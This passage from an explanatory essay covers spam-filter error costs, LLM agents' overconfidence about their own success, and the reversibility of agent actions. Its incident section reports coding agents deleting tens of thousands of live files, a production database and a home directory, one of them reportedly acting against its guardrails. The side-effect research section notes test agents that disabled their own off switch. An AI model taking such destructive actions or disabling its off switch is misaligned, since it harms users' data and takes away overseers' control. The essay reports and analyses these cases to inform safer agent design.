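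He concluded that losing a real message is a different kind of error from missing spam. He treated missed spam as a rate to improve, and each lost message as a bug to fix. This is sensible with five cases in several thousand, because five are too few to estimate the true rate well and a programmer can read them all.

### A price for being unsure

Volunteers on the open-source project SpamBayes started with Graham's method but found its scores too extreme. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains that the formula scored most messages close to 0 or 1, including a significant number of legitimate messages close to 1. The volunteers replaced it with a method that calculates two numbers, one for how much a message looks like spam and one for how much it looks like legitimate mail. If both are high or both are low, the final score is near 0.5 and the filter labels the message "Unsure". Tim Peters,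 one of the developers, wrote in *How low can you go?* (2003) that this turned the "spectacular failures" of the old scoring into solid unsures.

Users generally agreed that the messages the filter marked "unsure" were hard to classify. A typical one was the first advertisement from a company the user had bought from, which looks like spam but may be welcome. After the user sorted it, the filter quickly learned to recognise that company's mail.

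The software uses two cut-offs, one for calling a message spam and a lower one for calling it legitimate. Peters (2002) explains in *Seeking a giant idle machine w/ a miserable corpus* that the testing tools put a price on each outcome and searched for the pair of cut-offs with the lowest total cost. Test output that a user posted to the project's mailing list shows prices of $10 for a blocked legitimate message, $1 for a missed spam and $0.20 for an unsure message. Developers of SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, copied all three into their own testing script.

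If p is the probability that a message is spam, these prices give three expected costs:

- Blocking the message costs 10(1 − p).
- Delivering it costs p.
- Marking it unsure costs 0.20.

If the filter can only block or deliver, it should block a message when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. With the unsure option, blocking is cheapest only if 10(1 − p) is below 0.20, so p must be above 98%. Delivering is cheapest only if p is below 20%. A cheap third option therefore raises the confidence required to block or to deliver. But if sorting an unsure message cost more than about $0.91, blocking or delivering would always cost less.

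In *Testing against someone else's corpora*, Pickett (2002) trained the filter on mail from his company and tested it on two colleagues' mailboxes. The first held 121 legitimate messages and 23 spams. With a single cut-off of 0.56, the filter blocked 9 of the legitimate messages, at a cost of $90. The software found two better cut-offs that would have marked 12 messages unsure and made no mistakes, at a cost of $2.40. The scores in the posted output show that raising the single cut-off to 0.715 would have blocked no legitimate mail and missed 7 spams, at a cost of $7. Most of the saving therefore came from raising the threshold, and the unsure class removed about two thirds of the remaining cost.

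A stricter threshold helped here because the filter's intermediate scoring method spread messages across the middle of the range, so wrongly blocked mail scored lower than most of the spam. The software also chose its cut-offs using the correct labels for these messages, so the cut-offs would probably work less well on new mail.

Setting messages aside for someone to check also has a cost when there are many of them. In *More experiments with weaktest.py*, Peters (2002) quotes a test on 6,540 messages in which the filter lost 2 legitimate messages, missed 2 spams and marked 336 messages unsure. The total cost was $89.20, including $67.20 for having somebody look at the unsure messages.

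### Which messages the best filters lost

These early tests were small or artificial. Ling-Spam, for example, had no email headers, and its messages were shuffled randomly, so a filter could train on near-copies of the messages it was tested on. Cormack and Lynam (2006), in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, used every message that one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, which came to 9,038 legitimate messages and 40,048 spams. They fed the messages in order of arrival to eleven variants of six open-source filters. In most runs, they gave the filter the correct classification after each message.

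One comparison of spam filters concluded that they could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. The best result came from SpamAssassin using both its handwritten rules and its learning component. It lost 6 legitimate messages and missed 605 spam messages. Other filters did far worse on the same mail, and CRM114 lost 295 legitimate messages.

At λ = 999, SpamAssassin's total cost ratio is 40,048 / (999 × 6 + 605), or about 6, so it was worth having even if it deleted everything it blocked. Whether a filter is worth using depends heavily on how much of the mail it handles is spam, and spam made up 82% of this person's mail, compared with 17% of Ling-Spam. With the same error rates on Ling-Spam, SpamAssassin would lose 1 or 2 of the 2,412 legitimate messages on average, and its ratio would be about 0.3.

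In the same data, a SpamAssassin threshold set to minimise total errors would have cut the overall error rate from 1.24% to 0.69%. But it would have raised the share of legitimate mail lost more than twentyfold, from 0.07% to 1.62%.

Cormack and Lynam read the lost messages and sorted them by type. Personal mail made up about half of all the legitimate mail, yet four of the eleven variants lost none of it. The filters lost wanted advertising and first messages from strangers much more often than their small share of the mail would suggest. Cormack and Lynam suggest that the messages a filter is likely to lose may be less critical, which agrees with what Sahami and Graham each found in a handful of cases.

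Some of the lost mail could still have been important. Three of the six legitimate messages that SpamAssassin lost were responses to online transactions, a category that made up only 4% of legitimate mail. It includes receipts, passwords and travel itineraries, which can be critical to the person waiting for them. Poor filters can also lose many personal messages, as CRM114 did when it lost 135.

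People can also miss legitimate mail without a filter. The recipient started using one in 2002, after he overlooked two important messages among bursts of spam. The total cost ratio counts no lost legitimate mail for an unfiltered mailbox, so it makes filters look worse than they are. Cormack and Lynam argue that a good filter may lower the risk of missing something important, because its user has less to sort through.

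They decline to combine the two error rates into a single score. They quote the researcher Hidalgo, who objected in 2002 that there was no evidence that losing a message is 9 or 999 times worse than missing a spam, and that the true ratio varies widely. They add that when the best filters lose only a handful of messages in nearly 50,000, any score that multiplies those losses by a large number depends mostly on chance. Like Graham, they recommend examining every lost message individually.

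Gmail's spam filtering can be undone, but only for a limited time. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, suspected spam goes to a folder that the user can search, and Gmail permanently deletes it after 30 days. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* adds that users' reports help Gmail identify similar messages. Gmail deletes the messages whether or not anyone has opened the folder, so a user who trusts the filter too much to check will lose any real mail it caught.

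### How far the comparison with agents goes

Much of this applies to the assistant in the shared folder. A stricter threshold will not protect a file that the assistant is confidently wrong about, but making the action reversible will, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time. Graham's warning also applies to permission requests. Users of Claude Code approved the great majority of them, and people who almost always click "yes" may pay as little attention to the next request as they would to a spam folder that rarely contains real mail.

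Filters had much more data, however, because their users judged thousands of messages just by reading their mail. To be 95% confident that a filter loses less than 0.1% of legitimate mail, somebody has to watch it handle about 3,000 legitimate messages without losing any. One busy person receives that many in a few months. To test the assistant the same way, somebody would have to watch it handle 3,000 files that they know the team needs. In practice, the team may not find out that it needed a deleted spreadsheet until an auditor asks for it a year later, or may never find out.

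Email is also repetitive. Spammers send the same pitch to thousands of people, and a newsletter that a filter wrongly blocks this week will arrive in a similar form next week, after the user has corrected the mistake. An agent may delete a branch in the morning, overwrite a budget at noon and write to a customer in the afternoon, and it learns little from a correction to the deletion about how the customer will react. Losses in email were also mostly independent, whereas an agent can build an afternoon's work on a file that it overwrote by mistake.

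The largest difference between email filters and agents is probably that a filter has only one risky action. By replacing deletion with a spam folder, designers made every wrongly blocked message recoverable for a while. An agent's designers have to find a recoverable substitute for each tool's risky actions, and a sent email has no equivalent of the spam folder. A filter also works in a mailbox whose owner wants it there, so ownership is rarely in question, but the question arises for every file an agent handles in a shared folder.

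Agents have some advantages over these filters. Graham stressed that spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, but usually nobody is disguising a needed spreadsheet as clutter. Most of these filters also classified a message from its contents and headers alone. The closest they had to a way of getting help was the unsure label, or the proposed riddle about the capital of France. The assistant can open the spreadsheet, search for other files that link to it, and write to the colleague who made it.

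## Why high confidence is hard to trust

A threshold of 99.5% protects the team's files only if the files that the assistant scores at 99.5% really are unneeded 99.5% of the time. Probabilities that match outcomes in this way are *calibrated*. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the definition as

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

where c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the prediction proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Of all the files that the assistant scores at 80%, for example, 80% should turn out to be unneeded.

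Suppose the assistant is overconfident: when it reports 99.5% confidence that a file is unneeded, it is right only 95% of the time. One deletion in 20 is then wrong instead of one in 200. If a needed file takes 200 minutes to rebuild, each deletion loses 10 minutes on average instead of the planned 1, while keeping the file would have taken less than 1. Underconfidence wastes much less time. If the assistant reports 97% for files that are unneeded 99.9% of the time, it keeps them all and wastes about 0.8 minutes on each.

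Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. If 90% of the files in a folder are clutter, an assistant that reports 90% confidence that each file is clutter is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell one file from another and will never reach a 99.5% threshold. A good estimate must also rank the files correctly. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

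### Counting the same evidence three times

In the most realistic test of Sahami's spam filter, only 92.3% of the messages it blocked were junk, although its threshold for blocking was a 99.9% probability of junk. *Naive Bayes* filters like this one assume that words occur independently, and that assumption alone can cause a gap this large. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "mortgage" appears ten times as often in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds that a message containing it is spam are 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Now suppose "lender" and "refinance" have the same ten-to-one ratio, but all three words always appear together in both kinds of mail. The extra words add no information, so the probability is still 91%, but the filter multiplies 10 × 10 × 10, gets odds of 1,000 to 1 and reports 99.9%.

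Elkan notes that these scores still tend to rank cases correctly. He proposes keeping them and choosing the cut-off from measured outcomes. Designers take messages already known to be spam or not, check what share at each score were spam, and set the cut-off where that share reaches the target. If 91% of messages scoring 99.9% are spam, and 99.9% of messages scoring 99.9999% are spam, the cut-off for a 99.9% target should be 99.9999%.

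The same method would work for the assistant if somebody recorded its scores and whether anyone later needed the files. But as with Graham's filter, no cut-off can separate a needed spreadsheet from clutter with the same score.

### Training on the cases near the threshold

Standard training methods optimize for overall accuracy or for accurate probabilities across all messages. Much of that effort is wasted when a spam filter has a strict threshold for blocking mail. The filter will deliver an obviously personal email whatever its exact score. It will also deliver spam that looks just like real mail, because catching it would mean losing too many real messages.

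In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) tested two ways to train a spam filter that rarely blocks legitimate mail. *Weighting* counts each legitimate message ten times in training. *Two-stage filtering* trains an ordinary filter, removes the messages it rates unlikely to be spam from the training data, and trains a second filter on the rest. Those remaining messages are the spam that a strict filter could catch and the legitimate mail it might wrongly block. The second filter checks new mail only if the first rates it suspicious.

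The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, used mail that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. They trained on 765,000 messages from July to November 2005 and tested on 150,000 from the first half of December. The table shows how much less spam got through when the same share of legitimate mail was lost.

| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | About 18% less | About 10% less |
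| Two-stage filtering | About 18% less | About 25% less |
| Both | Just over 20% less | Up to 40% less |

At the strictest settings, where the filters lost under 6% of legitimate mail, using both methods was no better than two-stage filtering alone. The ordinary filter treated words such as "unsubscribe" and "click" as signs of spam. These words were less informative to the specialised filter, probably because newsletters that people want also contain them. For the assistant in the shared folder, build caches are easy cases, and it would benefit more from training on files that look abandoned but may be signed contracts.

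The gain from weighting contradicts Elkan's argument that rebalancing does little for Bayesian classifiers. Yih and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothing, which adds a small amount to every word count so that an unseen word doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose a word appears in one of ten legitimate messages. With smoothing, the filter estimates its frequency in legitimate mail as 2/11, twice the 1/11 for a word that never appears. If each legitimate message counts ten times, the estimates become 11/101 and 1/101, an elevenfold difference, so the weighted filter is much more sensitive to any sign that a message is legitimate.

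Yih's team measured only how well the filters ranked messages near a strict cut-off, not whether their probabilities were accurate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that the probabilities of rebalanced models were badly inflated, so a designer who trains this way still has to set the cut-off from measured outcomes.

Those measurements also contain errors, because roughly 3% of the volunteers' labels were wrong, such as phishing messages marked as good. When a filter appeared to lose 3% of legitimate mail or less, most of those losses were labelling mistakes. Among 10,000 messages marked as legitimate, a filter with a true error rate of 0.1% would lose ten, and about 300 wrong labels could easily hide them.

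### How well agents predict their own success

Users can ask a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark. Another copy of each model then inspected the finished work with read-only access and estimated the probability that it was correct.

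| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good work from bad, with AUROCs of 51% to 58%. Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. When the models made predictions before starting, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

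Working through a task doesn't reliably make a model's confidence more accurate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a probability of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell by 46 points on tasks the model went on to solve and by 38 on tasks it failed, so falling confidence was a poor sign of failure.

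Bad estimates lead to bad decisions even when the decision rule is sound. Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so a model should accept only if its chance of success was above 50%. They chose the contracts so that each model had an even chance of being able to do the work. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

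In longer runs, an agent can make a confident mistake early. Lin and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Software checked whether each step took the agent further from its goal. In runs with an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Average confidence in that step was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's.

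Averaging over a whole run can hide the steps where an agent's confidence is wrong. Lin's team also had a larger Qwen model answer 300 questions by searching for information. It underestimated its chance of success by 17 points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together cut the measured error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Elkan's remedy therefore needs separate measurements for early and late steps. A more capable model doesn't necessarily need less correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, but it was overconfident at every step and its overall calibration was worse.

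Several remedies partly help. When Kaddour's team told the reviewing model to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a reviewer had given a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would drop the new field and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally. Adjusting the model's original estimates to match measured outcomes worked better, with a calibration error of 1 point versus 30 for bug-hunting.

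Such an adjustment can also lower calibration error while leaving forecasts that don't help separate successful runs from failing ones. Lin's Llama model tended to give failing runs higher chances of success than successful ones, with an AUROC of 29%. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to almost zero by replacing nearly every forecast with about 11%.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for stating probabilities close to the outcome of each run. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. The trained model could often recognise at the start which tasks it would fail, but it still struggled to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An agent deciding whether to carry out its next deletion needs the second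 ability more.

Other researchers look for evidence that the agent doesn't put into words. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates success from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words throughout a run, because the final action alone leaves out most of what happened. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared that method with others on three small coding models and three kinds of task. A single overall score from the word probabilities had AUROCs of 45% to 70%, the whole-run method 58% to 80%, and a simple classifier using the model's internal activations at each action 65% to 84%. The classifier is a clear improvement, but even at 84%, a randomly chosen failure outranks a randomly chosen success about one time in six.

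### How many trials a low error rate takes

These studies could expose gaps of 40 points with a few hundred tasks. Checking a claim of 99.5% or 99.9% takes far more. If an agent's true error rate is q, its chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

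For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 3,000 trials, as it did for spam filters. If the agent makes one mistake, the number needed rises to about 4,700. The trials also have to be actions for which the agent reported the confidence level being tested, since thousands of easy deletions reported at 99.99% reveal little about deletions reported at 99.5%.

Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over enough actions. If each action independently has probability q of error, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 0.1% error rate and 1,000 actions, that chance is 63%.

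| Error rate | Error-free trials needed to rule it out | Chance of an error in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |

A batch of deletions can be worth doing even if it will probably include a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1% and 200 minutes per lost file, 1,000 deletions save 999 minutes and lose about 200 on average. But a user who expects a careful agent never to lose anything will probably be disappointed within the first thousand files. For the manuscript that takes 300 hours to rewrite, the acceptable error rate was about 1 in 18,000, and testers would need some 54,000 trials without an error to show that an agent meets it.

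All of these figures assume that errors are independent. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a single coin flip decides whether each of two steps succeeds. The agent correctly reports a 50% chance for each step, and multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. In Qwen's household runs, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps suggested that 49% of runs would get through them without an error, but 62% did, because the errors were concentrated in fewer runs.

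Errors can happen together when many actions rely on the same assumption. If 1,000 deletions all depend on one assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any mistake is only 0.1%, but that mistake would destroy all 1,000 files. The average loss is one file, the same as if each deletion had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed the post, which is no longer online, and the story rests on the developer's word. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. It finished most of its jobs, but one job was to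 rebuild a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but are links to folders elsewhere.

According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French programming site Developpez.com, the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. A script that empties a folder typically deletes the files in it, then does the same in each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link and leave the linked folder alone. This script followed the links and deleted files in the live project, even though its paths still began in the test environment.

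None of these accounts mentions a confidence estimate, but a high one would have been easy to justify, because files in a test environment are nearly always disposable. An agent that is 99.99% sure each file is disposable for this reason is assuming that the files are in the test environment. If there is a 1% chance that the folder contains links to live data, the expected loss is 1% of 48,218 files, or about 482, however sure the agent is that test files are disposable.

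The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mistake, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Measured outcomes give little protection against such errors. An agent could clear 3,000 ordinary test folders without a mistake, which would support a claim of 99.9% reliability on similar folders, and still delete live files the first time it encountered a junction.

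## What makes an action irreversible

The harm a confident mistake does depends partly on whether somebody can undo it, but reversibility and severity are separate. Suppose an agent updating permissions locks 40 people out of a shared folder on the morning of a deadline, and an administrator notices after an hour and restores everyone's access with a few clicks. The mistake was easy to reverse, but the team still lost 40 hours of work. If the agent instead misspells "regards" in an email to a client, nobody can take the email back, but the error does almost no harm.

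Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found an even more trivial example in SQLite, a common database program. They had a tool create a table with automatically numbered rows, then deleted the table. SQLite kept an empty internal table that it had added for the numbering, so the database did not return exactly to its earlier state, though few users would notice. They rate reversibility separately from severity, because an action that somebody can later reverse may do serious harm in the meantime.

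### Can anyone restore it, at whose cost, and will anyone notice?

Whether an action is irreversible depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who pays for the restoration, and whether somebody will notice the mistake while restoration is still possible.

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. This definition ignores cost, whereas *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it.

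An undo command may work in one setting and fail in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in plain text boxes came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor came back in none of them. In Git, the version-control program, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases. When a merge was in progress, it restored the files but lost the markers showing that the merge was unfinished.

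The work of restoring something often falls on people who had no part in the mistake. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course website. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours, after the site's founder upgraded to a support plan with faster responses. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a case in which an agent erased months of work. If the raw footage survives, editors can recreate the edit only by repeating that work.

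These questions determine the cost of a wrongful action, and so the cost ratio λ. Let q be the chance that somebody notices in time and the restoration works. The expected cost of a wrongful action is then

h + qr + (1 − q)L

where h is the harm done before anyone notices, r is the cost of restoring the earlier state and L is the loss if nobody can. For the 200-minute spreadsheet, suppose the team has backups, restoring a file takes 10 minutes, and there is a 95% chance that somebody misses the file before the backups expire. If its absence does no harm until then, the cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 minutes. The threshold for deleting falls from 99.5% to about 95%, and the assistant, at 97%, may delete the spreadsheet.

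That permission depends heavily on somebody noticing. With the same backups, if q drops below about 88%, the threshold rises above 97% and the assistant should keep the file.

### Lost files, replaced files and read messages

Deletion is reversible only if a good copy exists somewhere else. A copy on the same disk protects against a typing error in the file but not against an agent that wipes the disk. Copies can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

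Because an overwritten file still looks normal, people may take a long time to notice the loss, and the good copies expire in the meantime. The cloud hosting company Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its help page *Backups*. If an agent puts some wrong prices in a database and somebody notices on day 10, every surviving daily backup contains the wrong prices, but a weekly one from before the mistake still exists. By day 28 only a monthly backup can still have the correct prices, and after three months no scheduled backup has them.

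Overwriting a database can also destroy its data immediately and completely. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, Railway customer denseflux describes asking an agent to set up a new program alongside a live application. The agent created a database for the program but then connected the program to the live database, overwriting it. The customer's cheap hosting plan had no backups, and Railway sent an automated reply saying it did not restore data in such cases.

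Restoring an old version can overwrite later work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit four test files, then had a second writer change a different paragraph in each. Putting back the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody else had since added. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that checked only for that state would have counted the recovery as perfect.

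Backups can't undo a sent message because they can't erase what the recipient now knows. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

After a message is sent, a correction can fix a false statement if the recipient has not yet acted on it. If the assistant tells a client that a meeting is at 3 p.m. instead of 2 p.m., for example, a second message an hour later repairs nearly all the damage. But a correction cannot make anyone forget true information, so it does almost nothing if the assistant sends the client a list of everyone's salaries. The sender may also be slow to find out about a mistake, since often only the recipient can notice it.

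### What waiting is worth

If the agent will learn nothing more after its decision, an irreversible mistake is just another large loss. Losing 200 minutes of somebody's time is equally bad whether they spend it rebuilding a deleted file or repairing a damaged one, and λ accounts for both.

If an agent can learn something by waiting, it may do better to wait even when it is confident enough to delete. Suppose a file has no copy and would take 20 minutes to rebuild, while leaving it in the folder for good would waste 1 minute if nobody needs it. The agent is 97% sure that nobody does, which is above the 95.2% threshold for deleting at λ = 20. But the user knows whether the team needs the file and will answer a question within a week, and keeping an unneeded file for that long wastes only about 0.1 minutes.

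| Choice | Cost if nobody needs the file (97%) | Cost if somebody needs it (3%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Never delete | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Wait a week for the answer, then decide | 0.1 | 0 | About 0.10 |

Waiting is the best choice, saving about half a minute compared with deleting now, and never deleting is the worst. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A developer can leave the land alone and still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building on it, even if it turns out to have been worth more.

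The gain from waiting depends on both irreversibility and new information. Suppose somebody could restore the file in 2 minutes once the user answered, and nobody would need it before then. Deleting now would lose 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 minutes on average, less than the 0.1 minutes lost by waiting. Waiting would be better only if restoring the file took more than a little over 3 minutes. If the user were never going to answer, the assistant would waste 0.1 minutes and face the same decision a week later.

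The advice doesn't change much if the user is less likely to answer. If the assistant would delete the file anyway after a week of silence, waiting is still better as long as the chance of an answer is above about 16%. The user's time matters more, because waiting loses its advantage if reading and answering the question takes over half a minute.

A designer can bring option value back into the threshold formula by comparing deletion with the best alternative. In this example, that is waiting a week, which takes 0.1 minutes, rather than leaving the file in place, which takes 1 minute. The ratio of losses is then 200 instead of 20, and the assistant should delete immediately only if it is more than 99.5% sure. Irreversibility is therefore more than a large loss, because an agent that compares deleting now with never deleting will set its threshold too low, even if it knows exactly how bad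 the loss would be.

*Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible step in a longer task can limit which later corrections are possible. Suppose the assistant starts its clean-up by deleting an old-looking document that turns out to be an index of which spreadsheets are still in use. The index might take only ten minutes to rewrite, but without it the assistant will make worse decisions about every other file.

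Waiting can close off options too, as when an offer expires or a disk fills up. By this argument, the better choice is the one that leaves more useful options open, which for deletions nearly always means keeping the file a little longer.

### Measuring irreversibility in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in this field studied irreversible side effects well before language models could delete files. In their standard example, an agent earns a reward for crossing a room and breaks a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for the vase. Nobody can list everything an agent must not break, so the researchers looked for a general measure of damage to subtract from the reward.

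Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a side-effect penalty into a *baseline*, the state of the world that the agent's results are compared with, and a measure of how far the current state is from that baseline. At each step the agent receives its reward minus β times this distance, where β sets how much side effects matter. A large enough reward can still justify an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

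An obvious measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the agent's best chance of reaching state y from state x, reduced if getting there takes many steps. The penalty is then 1 − R(current; baseline). Its weakness is that every irreversible action receives the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

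*Relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and couldn't return exactly to the start whichever way it pushed. The simple measure treated both directions alike, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

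The formula does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but not by much. A folder of ten files, each either present or permanently deleted, has 1,024 possible states. Deleting one file makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The second deletion adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that had already deleted nine files would have little reason to spare the last, even if it was the manuscript. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback, but someone then has to decide which states matter more.

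The choice of baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change, causes separate problems. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. An assistant with this penalty might restore files that colleagues had deliberately deleted. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

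Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. This method fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. A driver who lets go of the wheel on a winding road will crash and spill any coffee in the car, so an agent that compares its actions with letting go would get no penalty for spilling the coffee.

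*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), considers which goals an agent can achieve rather than which states it can reach. It penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other reward functions, which can be arbitrary. The usual version penalises gains as well as losses. In one of Krakovna's tests with the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising every change may also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

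Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended the utility method to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With just one randomly generated extra goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects, but not all.

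Other researchers tried to learn reversibility from experience. Footage of a breaking vase looks wrong when played backwards, whereas footage of a door opening doesn't. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function whose value rises after hard-to-reverse changes, and penalises the agent for those rises. Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced reversibility-aware learning in 2021, which trains a classifier on the order of events. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the classifier predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. That paper trains a similar classifier to recognise when a learning agent may be stuck in a state it can't leave.

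*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists weaknesses of the 2021 approach. The classifier looks at a fixed window of time, so it can miss a return path that takes many steps, and it uses a single cut-off for every kind of action. *Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back to its earlier state, and adds an explicit step that returns it there. All such methods learn what is irreversible from examples, which is a problem for an agent with access to a company's data because collecting those examples could involve deleting production databases.

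Work on language-model agents since then has relied more on descriptions of tools than on trial and error. *POLAR* gives each proposed tool call a graded reversibility score, based on a structured description of how actions and objects relate. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves checkpoints of the agent's context and working environment, so the agent can go back and try again while keeping information about what went wrong. Like any checkpoint, these can restore only what the system can save, which does not include a customer's inbox.

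Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that assigns 536 tools to five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and labels 115 of them irreversible. To check the labels, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more cautious than the registry's. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

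### How PocketOS lost its data and got it back

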